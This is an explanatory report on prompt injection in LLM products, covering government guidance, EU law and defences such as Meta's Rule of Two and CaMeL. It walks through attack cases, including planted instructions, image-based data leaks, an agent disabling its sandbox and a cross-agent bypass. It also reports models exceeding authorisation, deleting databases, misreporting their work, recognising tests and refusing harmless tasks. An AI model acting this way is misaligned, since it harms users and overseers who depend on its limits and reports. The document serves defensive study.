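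GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved over safety concerns, had done better than its predecessors on complex tasks without human help, but worse on tests of whether its actions matched what the user intended. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, it sometimes went ahead without asking permission and tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It also gave false accounts of what it had done more often than the previous model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

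GPT-6.1 Astra did all of this without a prompt injection. Its instructions came from an authorized person, and it exceeded them. OpenAI tests for the two problems separately. Its safety report on the earlier model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), covers prompt injection in the chapter on robustness and obeying restrictions in the chapter on alignment. A model could get better at either resisting prompt injection or obeying restrictions while getting worse at the other.

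Even so, a tendency to exceed permissions can help an attacker. For example, Cursor's agent turned off its own sandbox to run a planted command. An agent that stopped at the restriction would have been safer, even if it had tried to follow the injected command. Limits on an agent's tools and permissions also help in both situations, because ordinary code can enforce them regardless of why the agent acts.

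OpenAI kept the underlying model for later versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the interval as time to establish stronger safeguards. OpenAI's developer guide says the new model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intention is unclear, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. This behaviour is desirable given the problem with authorisation.

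In its safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The delay therefore seems to have spared users a model worse than the one they had, without fully fixing the reporting problem that Jain had named. The blogger thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models advance. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its results a weaker guide to how it behaves at work.

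OpenAI's previous model had done better on honest reporting than GPT-6.1 Astra, so the company had a standard to compare the new model with and could leave customers on the older one while it worked on the new one. It has no earlier model that resists every prompt injection. Postponing a release because of prompt injection would leave customers with an older product that has the same weakness, unless OpenAI also removed some of the product's connections.

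### Products withdrawn for other reasons

Atlas, Gemini CLI and Salesforce's connection to Drift did disappear, but their vendors did not attribute this to prompt injection.

When researchers demonstrated injections in products that customers were already using, the vendors in these cases usually restricted one ability and kept the integration running. The limits on Bing Chat's images and on Agentforce's web addresses, for example, disrupted customers' work much less than losing the assistant would have. Microsoft could hold back Recall more easily because it had not yet released it, and could leave the Windows agents switched off more easily because nobody's daily work depended on them.

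## Government guidance from 2023 to 2026

While vendors mostly reacted to demonstrated attacks, government security agencies have tried to act earlier by telling the companies that build and buy LLM integrations what not to attempt. In 2023 the agencies asked for caution with an immature technology. By May 2026, six of them were advising organisations to give agents only low-risk work. None of the agencies discussed here asked for a general halt, and most of their advice is voluntary.

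### Two warnings in the summer of 2023

According to CISPA, Greshake and colleagues' first paper led to a position paper by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). On 18 July 2023, the BSI added a formal cybersecurity warning, published in English as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023).

The BSI had partly reproduced the published attacks. It knew of no reliable defence that did not also "significantly limit functionality". It recommended keeping the LLM away from insecure sources or having a person authorise potentially critical actions. It also advised companies to allow the LLM only the actions its task requires, and suggested making those actions reversible or confining them to a sandbox.

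Excluding outside e-mail would stop the attack in the inbox example, but an approval step might miss the image that carries the data out. The BSI also saw a risk that a manipulated chatbot might convince the user to approve a malicious action. Users can't rely on checking the source themselves either, because a web server can send a chatbot different content from what it sends a person.

The warning quotes OpenAI, which had told developers on 13 June 2023 that they could protect their applications by using information only from trusted tools and by asking users to confirm actions such as sending an e-mail or making a purchase. These precautions were much the same as the BSI's, but OpenAI left the image leak in its own ChatGPT open until December.

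The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) followed on 30 August with *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, in which David C compared LLMs to beta software, a test version that may still have serious faults. He wrote that a company might not let such a product make transactions for a customer, and should be just as careful with an LLM.

He gave the example of a bank whose assistant answers questions about a customer's account. An attacker sends the customer a transaction request with an injection hidden in the reference field. When she asks whether she is spending more this month, the assistant processes the reference and sends her money to the attacker. To prevent this, the bank should design the system so that the LLM can only take actions whose worst outcome the bank could accept. This test is practical because the bank only has to check which transfers the assistant can make,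 not estimate how often an injection works.

The comparison with beta software was less helpful because it suggested that the problem was temporary, since developers normally fix a beta version before releasing it. David C warned in the same post that prompt injection might be inherent in LLMs, but a reader could easily have concluded that the right response was to wait a year or two.

### December 2025: choosing the use

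In his post of 8 December 2025, David C no longer encouraged hope for a complete fix. He wrote that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs". A company following this advice would decide which tasks it can give LLMs while they remain unsafe, rather than wait for them to become safe enough.

He advises first making sure that developers know prompt injection exists, and that the people responsible for the risk know no product or appliance will remove it. He also advises developers to assume, when designing a system, that a successful attacker can use every tool the LLM can call. They should therefore concentrate on deterministic controls that limit what the system can do, rather than only trying to keep malicious text away from the LLM.

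He still sees some value in guardrails, such as marking outside text as data, which can make an attack harder. But he is wary of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword them in endless ways. He also warns buyers about any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

He suggests logging enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including all of the LLM's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers will probably need several attempts, so a series of failed calls could reveal an attack before it succeeds. This should work best for a system a company has built for itself. An attacker can buy a subscription to a widely sold assistant and practise on it, so the first e-mail the victim receives may work.

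The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* took the post to mean that companies might have to limit what they use LLMs for. It also noted a drawback of the rule the post recommends for lowering an LLM's privileges: the rule's author admits it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

### Six agencies on agents, May 2026

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The five include the NCSC and, from the US, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The agencies divide the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario. Most of the categories have close parallels in the cases from business software.

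| Risk category | The agencies' scenario | A similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege: an agent has more access than it needs | An attacker uses a purchasing agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments | Now Assist agents fetched a restricted ticket for an employee who could not open it |
| Design and configuration: old permissions, outdated lists, weak separation | A support agent relies on permissions it checked at start-up, and an attacker reaches the agents that handle billing | Salesforce's list of permitted domains included one that had expired |
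| Behaviour: an agent acts in ways nobody intended, or follows an attacker | An agent that installs updates also deletes firewall logs because a malicious insider asked it to | Cursor's agent turned off its sandbox to run a planted command |
| Structural: faults spread between connected agents and tools | A malicious tool sends instructions back to an agent and compromises another one | Copilot in Word copied hidden instructions into new reports |
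| Accountability: nobody can trace what caused an action | Several agents produce a wrong payment or record, and their logs are too fragmented to explain it | Slack AI's answer did not cite the attacker's message |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners treat prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from LLMs, rather than as a category of its own. They give the example of a phishing e-mail that causes a mail-monitoring agent to download malware, and warn that a web search can also bring an injection into the prompt. This classification makes sense because the damage from the same injection can vary greatly with the agent's privileges and connections.

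Their countermeasures are uneven. They recommend filters that detect malicious instructions, but say that controls on an agent's input can only "partially mitigate" many common risks. They also write that LLM agents should consider how trustworthy a source is when making decisions, which leaves the judgement to the component the attacker is trying to fool. Their advice on human approval is better because the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need it.

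The guidance lists more than 100 recommended practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, but it does not rank them by how well they protect against prompt injection. A company could adopt the easier ones, such as a filter and better logs, and claim to follow much of the guidance while its agent still had access to every customer record. David C's shorter post is more useful here because he says which kind of control to put first.

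### Only low-risk and non-sensitive tasks

The strictest advice is in the introduction, which says organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since a company may be able to simplify or drop the task.

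Taken literally, this limit would rule out much of what vendors sell, because the products handle sensitive material. Agentforce works with customer records, e-mail agents handle private correspondence, and coding agents often run on machines that hold the keys to an employer's servers. The agencies probably don't mean it literally, because they also want several agents and a person to agree on high-stakes actions. A company that gave agents only low-risk tasks would hardly need that rule. In their conclusion, the agencies advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, which suggests that the limit applies to the first stage of adoption.

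Readers could take different rules from the official summaries. CISA's announcement (2026) included the warning against broad access but left out the limit to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In a blog post reprinted by New Business, the NCSC did tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. It added that an agent is "not ready for deployment" if they cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

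The agencies do not define "low-risk", and a task's name is a poor guide to its risk. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an incident at PocketOS, a company that makes software for automotive businesses. During a routine task, the company's agent encountered mismatched credentials and deleted a production database and its backups. According to the chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. No attacker was involved, but one could have used the same permission through prompt injection. A company should therefore judge the risk by the most harmful action the agent could take, as David C recommended in 2023.

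In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of the NCSC says more research is needed on how to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk. He was discussing agents that defend computer networks, but a business that lets an agent change records has the same problem.

### When an organisation may go further

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend expanding an agent's access and independence in phases. They advise organisations to keep human oversight and continue evaluating the agent at each phase, using the results to decide whether to widen its role or remove some of its access. The agencies also want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default.

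This is more orderly than giving an agent an employee's full access on the first day, but the agencies don't specify how many attacks an agent should withstand before it may handle customer data, or who should run the tests. Later in the same document, they describe current evaluation methods as so limited that reliable validation of an agent's security is "nearly impossible". The decision to expand therefore depends on tests that the agencies do not consider reliable.

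An organisation could respond by never moving past the first phase, or it could decide whether to move on using facts it can check without measuring the LLM's resistance to prompt injection, such as whether the agent can contact an outside server or whether someone can undo its changes. The second approach fits the agencies' concluding advice to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

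### What falls to vendors and what to buyers

Each part of the guidance lists its main readers. The part on design is mostly for developers, who should give each agent its own identity and build in points where a person can interrupt it. The part on development is for developers and vendors, and covers adversarial testing, injection filters and a way to return to an earlier version. The parts on deployment and operation are for vendors and operators. An operator here is usually the company that bought the product.

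Buyers therefore share responsibility for threat modelling, phased deployment, minimal privileges, human approval and monitoring. They are well placed to do many of these tasks, because a vendor can't know which of a customer's files are sensitive or which employee should approve a refund. Other tasks require access a buyer may not have. The agencies want operators to monitor all of an agent's operations, including its internal processes, but when an assistant runs on the vendor's servers, the customer can monitor only what the vendor chooses to show.

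Vendors and customers also share responsibility for safe default settings, so each can easily leave them to the other. In the PipeLeak case, Salesforce at first said that customers could have switched on confirmation for e-mails. The agencies recommend human approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, including "network egress", meaning data leaving the network. An e-mail containing other customers' records seems to qualify. By that standard, the setting that Salesforce changed after press coverage should have been on from the start.

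The guidance doesn't require anyone to act. A disclaimer at the end describes its contents as general information, not legal advice, and the agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on it. A buyer could still make parts of it binding by writing them into a contract with a vendor.

### Official advice after the summer's incidents

In July and August 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents had attacked or entered outside systems during tests. Governments responded with further advice. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its warning about agents and again listed prompt injection among the dangers. Also in July, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), Canada's version of the joint guidance.

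The NCSC issued interim advice on 20 August, which formal guidance will later replace. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that organisations should not rely solely on safeguards built into a model or an agent framework. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends running the agent in a sandbox and, where possible, blocking all network connections except those on a list. Each agent should have its own identity and, if possible, short-lived credentials. The organisation should also be able to halt an agent immediately.

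The NCSC wrote this guidance because agents had acted without permission, not because of prompt injection, but limiting network connections helps against both. It warned that agents might find a way out of their sandbox. Rubrik's researchers had already found a way out of the sandbox in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

American agencies took a narrower approach in October. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CISA and the NSA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with "rogue" agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the agencies' definition treats an action caused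 by prompt injection as an instructed one, so it doesn't count as a loss of control over the agent.

That exclusion has some logic, since OpenAI also tests for the two faults separately. But a company that discovers its agent has sent out customer records will not know at first whether the agent exceeded its instructions or followed an outsider's. The company needs to cut off the agent and save the logs before it can find out.

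The main texts differ in what they ask organisations to give up.

| Text | What organisations should refrain from | When they may do more |
|---|---|---|
| BSI, July 2023 | Letting an LLM use insecure sources, or letting it take critical actions without a person's authorisation | After a risk analysis of the particular use |
| NCSC, August 2023 | Trusting an LLM more than beta software, for example with a customer's transactions | When the organisation can accept the worst permitted outcome |
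| NCSC, December 2025 | Using an LLM where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk | When the design reduces the risk to a tolerable level |
| Six agencies, May 2026 | Giving agents sensitive or high-risk tasks, or broad access | In phases, depending on continuous evaluation |
| NCSC, August 2026 | Relying only on a model's or framework's own safeguards | When the extra autonomy is proportionate to the organisation's tolerance for risk |

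The last column leaves nearly every decision to the organisation. In 2023, the BSI gave companies the option of keeping insecure sources away from the LLM. The 2026 guidance assumes that agents will process outside text and is meant to limit what they can do afterwards. This is closer to how companies use these products, but the result depends on how carefully each company sets its agent's permissions.

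Security companies have generally agreed with the direction of this advice. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, quoted in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, said the NCSC was right to ask how much autonomy each use has earned. He expected companies to overlook the cost of monitoring an agent as closely as a human user, which "nobody budgets for". He added that Checkmarx builds agents with such controls. David Soto, head of information security at Trellix, was less impressed, telling IT Brew that the US government's efforts were "barely starting" and that it should adapt existing rules to make clear how they apply to agents.

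Governments also want the benefits of AI for themselves. The *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's cyber security centre (NCSC-IE), examines the risks of integrating AI into public services, but says the centre is "fully supportive" of adopting it there. This may partly explain why official texts recommend using AI carefully more readily than not using it.

### Binding law

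Some binding laws cover the consequences of prompt injection, though they were not written for it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk. A company whose assistant sends customers' records to an attacker can't avoid this duty by blaming the LLM. The regulation does not prescribe specific controls, so a regulator would have to decide whether the company's precautions were adequate.

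The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to addressing prompt injection. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 15 will require these systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Planted instructions fit that description well, although the article does not mention prompt injection by name.

Whether a system is high-risk under the Act depends mainly on its purpose. In David C's example, an LLM scores job applications and a candidate hides text telling it to approve him. The Act lists software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, so the duty would normally cover this system. It would normally not cover an assistant that summarises a sales team's inbox, even if one e-mail could make the assistant leak the whole mailbox. The Act's categories reflect how badly a system's decisions could affect people,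 so they are a poor measure of how much an attacker could steal.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, covers a wider range of software. Manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and deal with any found later. Under the original timetable, most of these duties apply from December 2027. It is unclear how the duties apply to prompt injection. If an LLM's general tendency to follow planted text counted as a known exploitable vulnerability, it would be hard to sell any LLM integration lawfully. A regulator is more likely to apply the rule to a specific flaw, such as an image filter that an attacker can bypass. The Act covers remote processing only where it forms part of a product, so its effect on purely online assistants is less certain.

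In the UK, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still before Parliament in May 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). In Australia, the Department of Home Affairs has gone further, issuing a mandatory direction to government entities after an incident involving Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*. Private companies that buy the same kind of software still have only the voluntary guidance.

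## Proposals to limit what an integration may do

Official guidance mostly leaves each organisation to decide which tasks are safe enough for an LLM. Meta and several groups of researchers have proposed more exact rules. They assume that some injections will succeed, so their rules limit what an attacker could then do. A company that followed such a rule could still release LLM integrations, but only those in which something other than the LLM limits the possible damage.

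The pessimistic assumption has good support. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, writing as simonw, 2025) reports that a team including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind defeated 12 published guardrails, most of them in over 90% of attempts, once the attackers could adapt.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties that an agent can have:

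- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" proposes that, until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these three abilities in one session: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. A session lasts until the LLM starts again with an empty context. If an agent needs all three abilities in the same session, a person or another reliable check should have to approve what it does.

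The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta, which covers only data theft. Property C includes changing records as well as sending them out, so the rule also applies to an agent that deletes files or approves payments.

Meta uses an invented e-mail assistant to explain the permitted pairs. The last column spells out what each one would mean for an employee.

| Pair | What the assistant may do | What the user loses |
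|---|---|---|
| A and B | Read all incoming mail and the whole mailbox, but send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft | Automatic replies to new contacts |
| A and C | Read strangers' mail and send freely, but without any private data, for example in a test environment | Nearly everything, since it cannot use her earlier correspondence |
| B and C | Use the mailbox and send freely, but process mail only from trusted senders | Summaries of and replies to mail from new customers, job applicants and other strangers |

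For most businesses, A and B is the only pair of properties that leaves an inbox assistant useful. Microsoft 365 Copilot appeared to have roughly that pair until EchoLeak, in which an automatically loaded image gave it property C without anyone intending it. A company that applies the rule therefore has to find every route by which data can leave. Meta's example of a travel assistant accounts for this by letting the assistant open web addresses from trusted sources, but not addresses it has put together itself.

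The pair B and C depends on knowing whom to trust. But a trusted colleague can forward a stranger's message, and Måløy's hidden instructions spread through reports that colleagues had written with Copilot. For a coding agent with B and C, Meta suggests filtering all material by author.

An agent may also change from one pair to another during a session. In Meta's example, an agent searches the web without access to private data, then loses outside communication before it opens internal systems. The web pages are still in its context, so it ends with A and B. The loss must be permanent, because an agent that regained outside communication would have all three.

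### Harm with only two properties

Meta's original diagram marked the combination of A (untrusted input) and C (the power to change things) as "safe". In an online discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that an agent with both can do harm even without access to private data. For instance, an e-mail agent with an empty mailbox could still send phishing messages to thousands of people. He added that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple.

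The other pairs can fail too. An assistant with A and B can give its user a false summary of a contract because an outsider's e-mail told it to. An agent with B and C can do serious damage without any attacker, as PocketOS found when its agent deleted a production database.

Meta describes its rule as protection against the worst consequences of prompt injection, and puts false answers and an agent's own mistakes outside its scope. The rule is useful for rejecting dangerous designs, but an agent that satisfies it may still be unsuitable for a particular task. A company would also have to ask which harms remain possible with the two properties it has kept.

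### Privileges that drop to the writer's level

David C recommends limiting an LLM's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. He reasons that a company would not give a random outsider access to its privileged tools, so it should not give that access to an LLM reading the outsider's e-mail.

An inbox contains text by many people. The natural extension of the rule is to allow only what the user and all of these authors may do:

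`allowed = user's privileges ∩ privileges of every author read so far`

The symbol ∩ stands for the overlap between the sets. After one e-mail from a stranger, the overlap contains almost nothing inside the company.

This rule would limit some products more than others. In Costello's test of ServiceNow's Now Assist, an employee with few rights filed a ticket that made an administrator's agent fetch a restricted ticket. Under the rule, the agent would have lost access to the restricted ticket as soon as it processed the employee's text. The administrator would have lost little, because she had only asked the agent to categorise a ticket. Slack AI would lose much more of its usefulness. After reading a public message, it could no longer search a private channel whose members did not include the message's author, so it could not combine information from both in one answer.

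Removing an assistant's access to contracts when it reads an outsider's e-mail does not protect a contract it has already opened, because the text is still in its context and the assistant could include a passage in its answer. The company would have to process the e-mail in a separate session or restrict where the answer can go.

The software also has to identify who wrote each text, which is hard when people and programs copy text between systems. If the tracker in the Jira case had attributed the public tickets to the program that copied them, the agent would have kept privileges that the real author never had.

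### CaMeL: a plan made before reading anything

CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind, tracks where data came from while an agent works. It grew out of the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in April 2023. In that pattern, one LLM plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text. A second, quarantined LLM reads that text and has no tools.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a flaw that the DeepMind researchers found in Willison's own design. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and the quarantined LLM has to find Bob's address in meeting notes. An attacker who can add text to the notes cannot add a step to the plan, but can make the quarantined LLM return the attacker's address. The agent then carries out the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

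CaMeL adds a check for this. If a user asks it to find Bob's address in her last e-mail and remind him of tomorrow's meeting, it works as follows.

1. The planning LLM receives only her request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, a common programming language. In simplified form, the program might be:

```
mail = read_last_email()
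address = quarantined_llm("Find Bob's address", mail)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

2. CaMeL runs the program. At the second line, the quarantined LLM reads the e-mail and has to return an address. If the e-mail contains a planted instruction, the result may be wrong, but this LLM cannot send anything. The planning LLM never sees the result.

3. CaMeL's interpreter, the ordinary software that runs the program, records that the address came from the e-mail. It attaches this information to the address as a tag, which can also state who may read a piece of data. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. They differ from the capabilities in Hardy's 1988 proposal but serve a similar purpose by tying a decision to a particular object.

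4. Before the third line sends the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy. If the policy lists the address as trusted, CaMeL sends the message. Otherwise it can ask the user first.

The first two steps protect the plan. An e-mail can influence which of two planned branches the program takes, but it cannot add an action. The tags and policies protect the data that the planned actions use.

In the inbox example at the start, the employee asked only for a summary. CaMeL's program would fetch her messages, have the quarantined LLM summarise them and show the result. It would contain no search for contract files, so the attacker's e-mail could not start one. But the quarantined LLM would still read that e-mail alongside her other mail and could put the contents of her messages into an image address in the summary. To prevent that leak, CaMeL would need a policy for displaying the summary, or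 the window showing it would have to refuse such images.

Willison called CaMeL the first mitigation he had seen whose researchers claimed strong guarantees. He also quoted them as saying that it does not solve prompt injection.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where a coordinating agent gives work to several specialised agents. Ilia Shumailov, one of the paper's co-authors, had also worked on CaMeL.

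To test security, they adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks involving office work, banking, Slack and travel, and named the new version MultiAgentDojo. For each LLM and setting, they ran 949 tasks containing planted instructions. They also used 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment, to measure how much useful work the agents completed. Each pair of figures below gives the result without CaMeL and then with it.

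| LLM | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed, MultiAgentDojo | Tasks completed, AssetOpsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% → 0.0% | 69.1% → 53.6% | 88.4% → 67.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 86.6% → 73.2% | 87.5% → 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% → 0.5% | 78.4% → 38.1% | 81.2% → 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% → 0.4% | 76.3% → 42.3% | 75.9% → 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% → 0.0% | 27.8% → 13.4% | 64.3% → 20.5% |

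On average, the share of successful attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. The share of AssetOpsBench tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points, or by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models.

CaMeL is hardest to justify for GPT-5.5. It doubled the model's failure rate on ordinary MultiAgentDojo tasks, from 13.4% to 26.8%, and none of the attacks worked on the model even without protection. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this last result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, and that stronger ones might succeed. CaMeL's protection of the plan does not depend on how well the LLM recognises an attack.

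Most task failures occurred because the planning LLM had to write its program before it received any data. A normal agent can decide to run a second search after reading the results of the first, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already provides for it. In some AssetOpsBench tasks, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one. The coordinating program had no step to check for the mismatch, so it continued with the wrong data.

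Peters-Gill and colleagues see a trend towards smaller losses as models improve, though it is not very regular. Claude Fable 5 lost 21.4 points on AssetOpsBench, while the weaker GPT-4.1 lost 16.9. On MultiAgentDojo, Claude Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because the test resembled an attack, which makes its result hard to judge. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

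### The price of policies, and gaps in the tracking

All these tests ran CaMeL without any policies, so they measured the effect of fixing the plan in advance but not the effect of checking where data goes. Peters-Gill and colleagues left policies out partly because there were many to choose from and the results would have depended on the choice. A company that wants to use CaMeL has to choose its own policies.

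The checks can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching them on halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed, though the exact loss is uncertain because that part of the benchmark has only 16 ordinary tasks. The researchers have a rival system, which completed about as many tasks with its checks always on as CaMeL did with its checks off. It also resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. If the task-completion result carries over to other kinds of work, the number of tasks lost to checking data may depend a good deal on how developers build the system.

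Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program changes a value unless a customer's balance is above some limit. If the value stays the same, anyone who sees it learns that the balance is above the limit. But CaMeL does not tag the value as private, because the line that would have changed it never ran. This kind of tracking mistake has been known for decades, and developers can correct it.

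CaMeL's policies may be too limited for some companies. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend CaMeL, points out that the interpreter checks each action when it happens, based on the tool, its inputs and the origin of the data. This makes it awkward to write a rule about a whole run, such as one requiring an agent to eventually unlock any customer account it locks.

### When a protected agent instructs another

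The remaining 0.2% of successful attacks came from a weakness between agents. In another experiment, Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents with CaMeL and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The database holding the applications contained a planted instruction.

The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the text as untrusted data and kept to their plans. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which trusted the whole request because it came from its user. The messaging agent added a step that e-mailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the label marking the text as untrusted had been lost between agents.

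Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, if users can ask for ordinary combinations of tools, any such hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness as soon as one tool returns untrusted data. They fix this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, so that the receiving agent's planner never reads the data. With this change, no attack in their benchmark succeeded. The change lowered the share of tasks completed on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average, but by only 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

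The result is relevant to platforms such as ServiceNow's, where agents recruit one another. A vendor that protected each agent separately could truthfully call each one secure and still sell an insecure system.

### Six patterns, and what each one forbids

CaMeL is one of several ways to separate an agent's decisions from the text it reads. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six. The researchers, from IBM, Google, ETH Zurich and other organisations, think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current LLMs. They propose building agents for narrower purposes, designed so that untrusted text cannot trigger a harmful action once the agent has processed it.

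| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The LLM may not see the results of its actions, and may choose only from a fixed list | Very little through outside data, but the agent cannot handle requests that nobody foresaw |
| Plan, then execute | Results may not change which actions the agent takes | Change the contents of a planned action, such as the text of an e-mail |
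| Map-reduce | An LLM that reads a document may not use harmful tools or affect how the agent treats other documents | Get its own document into the wrong category |
| Dual LLM | The LLM with tools may not read untrusted text, and the LLM that reads it may not use tools | Falsify what the second LLM returns |
| Code, then execute | The agent may not depart from a program written before it reads the data | Change the data that the program handles |
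| Context minimisation | The user's request may not remain in the context once the LLM has turned it into a query | Plant text in the data that the query returns |

In a map-reduce system that collects invoices, for example, a separate LLM checks whether each file is an invoice and may answer only yes or no. Another LLM then e-mails the matching files to the accounts department. A malicious file can cause the LLM checking it to answer yes, but the attacker could have achieved the same by sending a false invoice.

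The patterns suit some jobs much better than others. A customer service chatbot that chooses from a fixed list of links loses little usefulness if customers mostly ask the same questions. A database agent that is not allowed to see its query results can still write one query and draw a chart, but it cannot tell whether the data answers the question.

An e-mail assistant is harder to protect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a user who tells the assistant to answer an e-mail with the information its sender wants. The assistant can plan to read the message, search the mailbox and send a reply, but the message has to influence what it searches for. The sender could therefore hide an instruction in the message that makes the assistant look for something more sensitive and conceal it in the reply. The assistant would still follow its plan and reply to the right person. The dual LLM pattern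 doesn't prevent this either, because the quarantined LLM writes the reply and can misuse any private data it receives. A safe design for this request would have to restrict which files the search can reach or have someone check the reply.

### Approval by a person

Meta's rule, CaMeL and the design patterns can all leave some decisions to a person. This works best when the action is rare and the user can judge it from what she sees. She can easily check an unfamiliar recipient's address, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even a careful user could miss data hidden in a long reply as invisible characters. They add that reviewing a draft is fairly easy on a desktop but could be much harder through a voice assistant.

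Skipping approval for internal mail would let an attacker make the assistant ask a colleague to ignore a security alert, even though no data would leave the company. The colleague would have good reason to believe the message.

People also get tired, so a good rule should not depend on employees always being alert. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and Meta says its own rule can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged.

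CaMeL can reduce the number of approval requests because its policies allow routine actions and require approval only for exceptions. The company then has to choose well which actions need approval.

Meta expects its rule to work poorly for some popular uses, such as agents that run in the background, where stopping to ask a person would disrupt the task. It plans to research whether other AI agents could supervise these agents. This would remove the delay, but the rule would no longer set the firm limit that makes it attractive, because it would depend on another LLM that an attacker might deceive.

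### Who writes the policies

Somebody also has to decide which recipients an agent may write to and which data it may combine. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, admits he has not fully mastered Amazon's cloud permission system. He is "deeply nervous" about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

Companies have an advantage over private users here, because an administrator can write the policies once for everyone. But the administrator must keep them up to date, which Salesforce failed to do with its own list of domains. If the policies block too much, employees will ask for exceptions or use another tool to finish their work.

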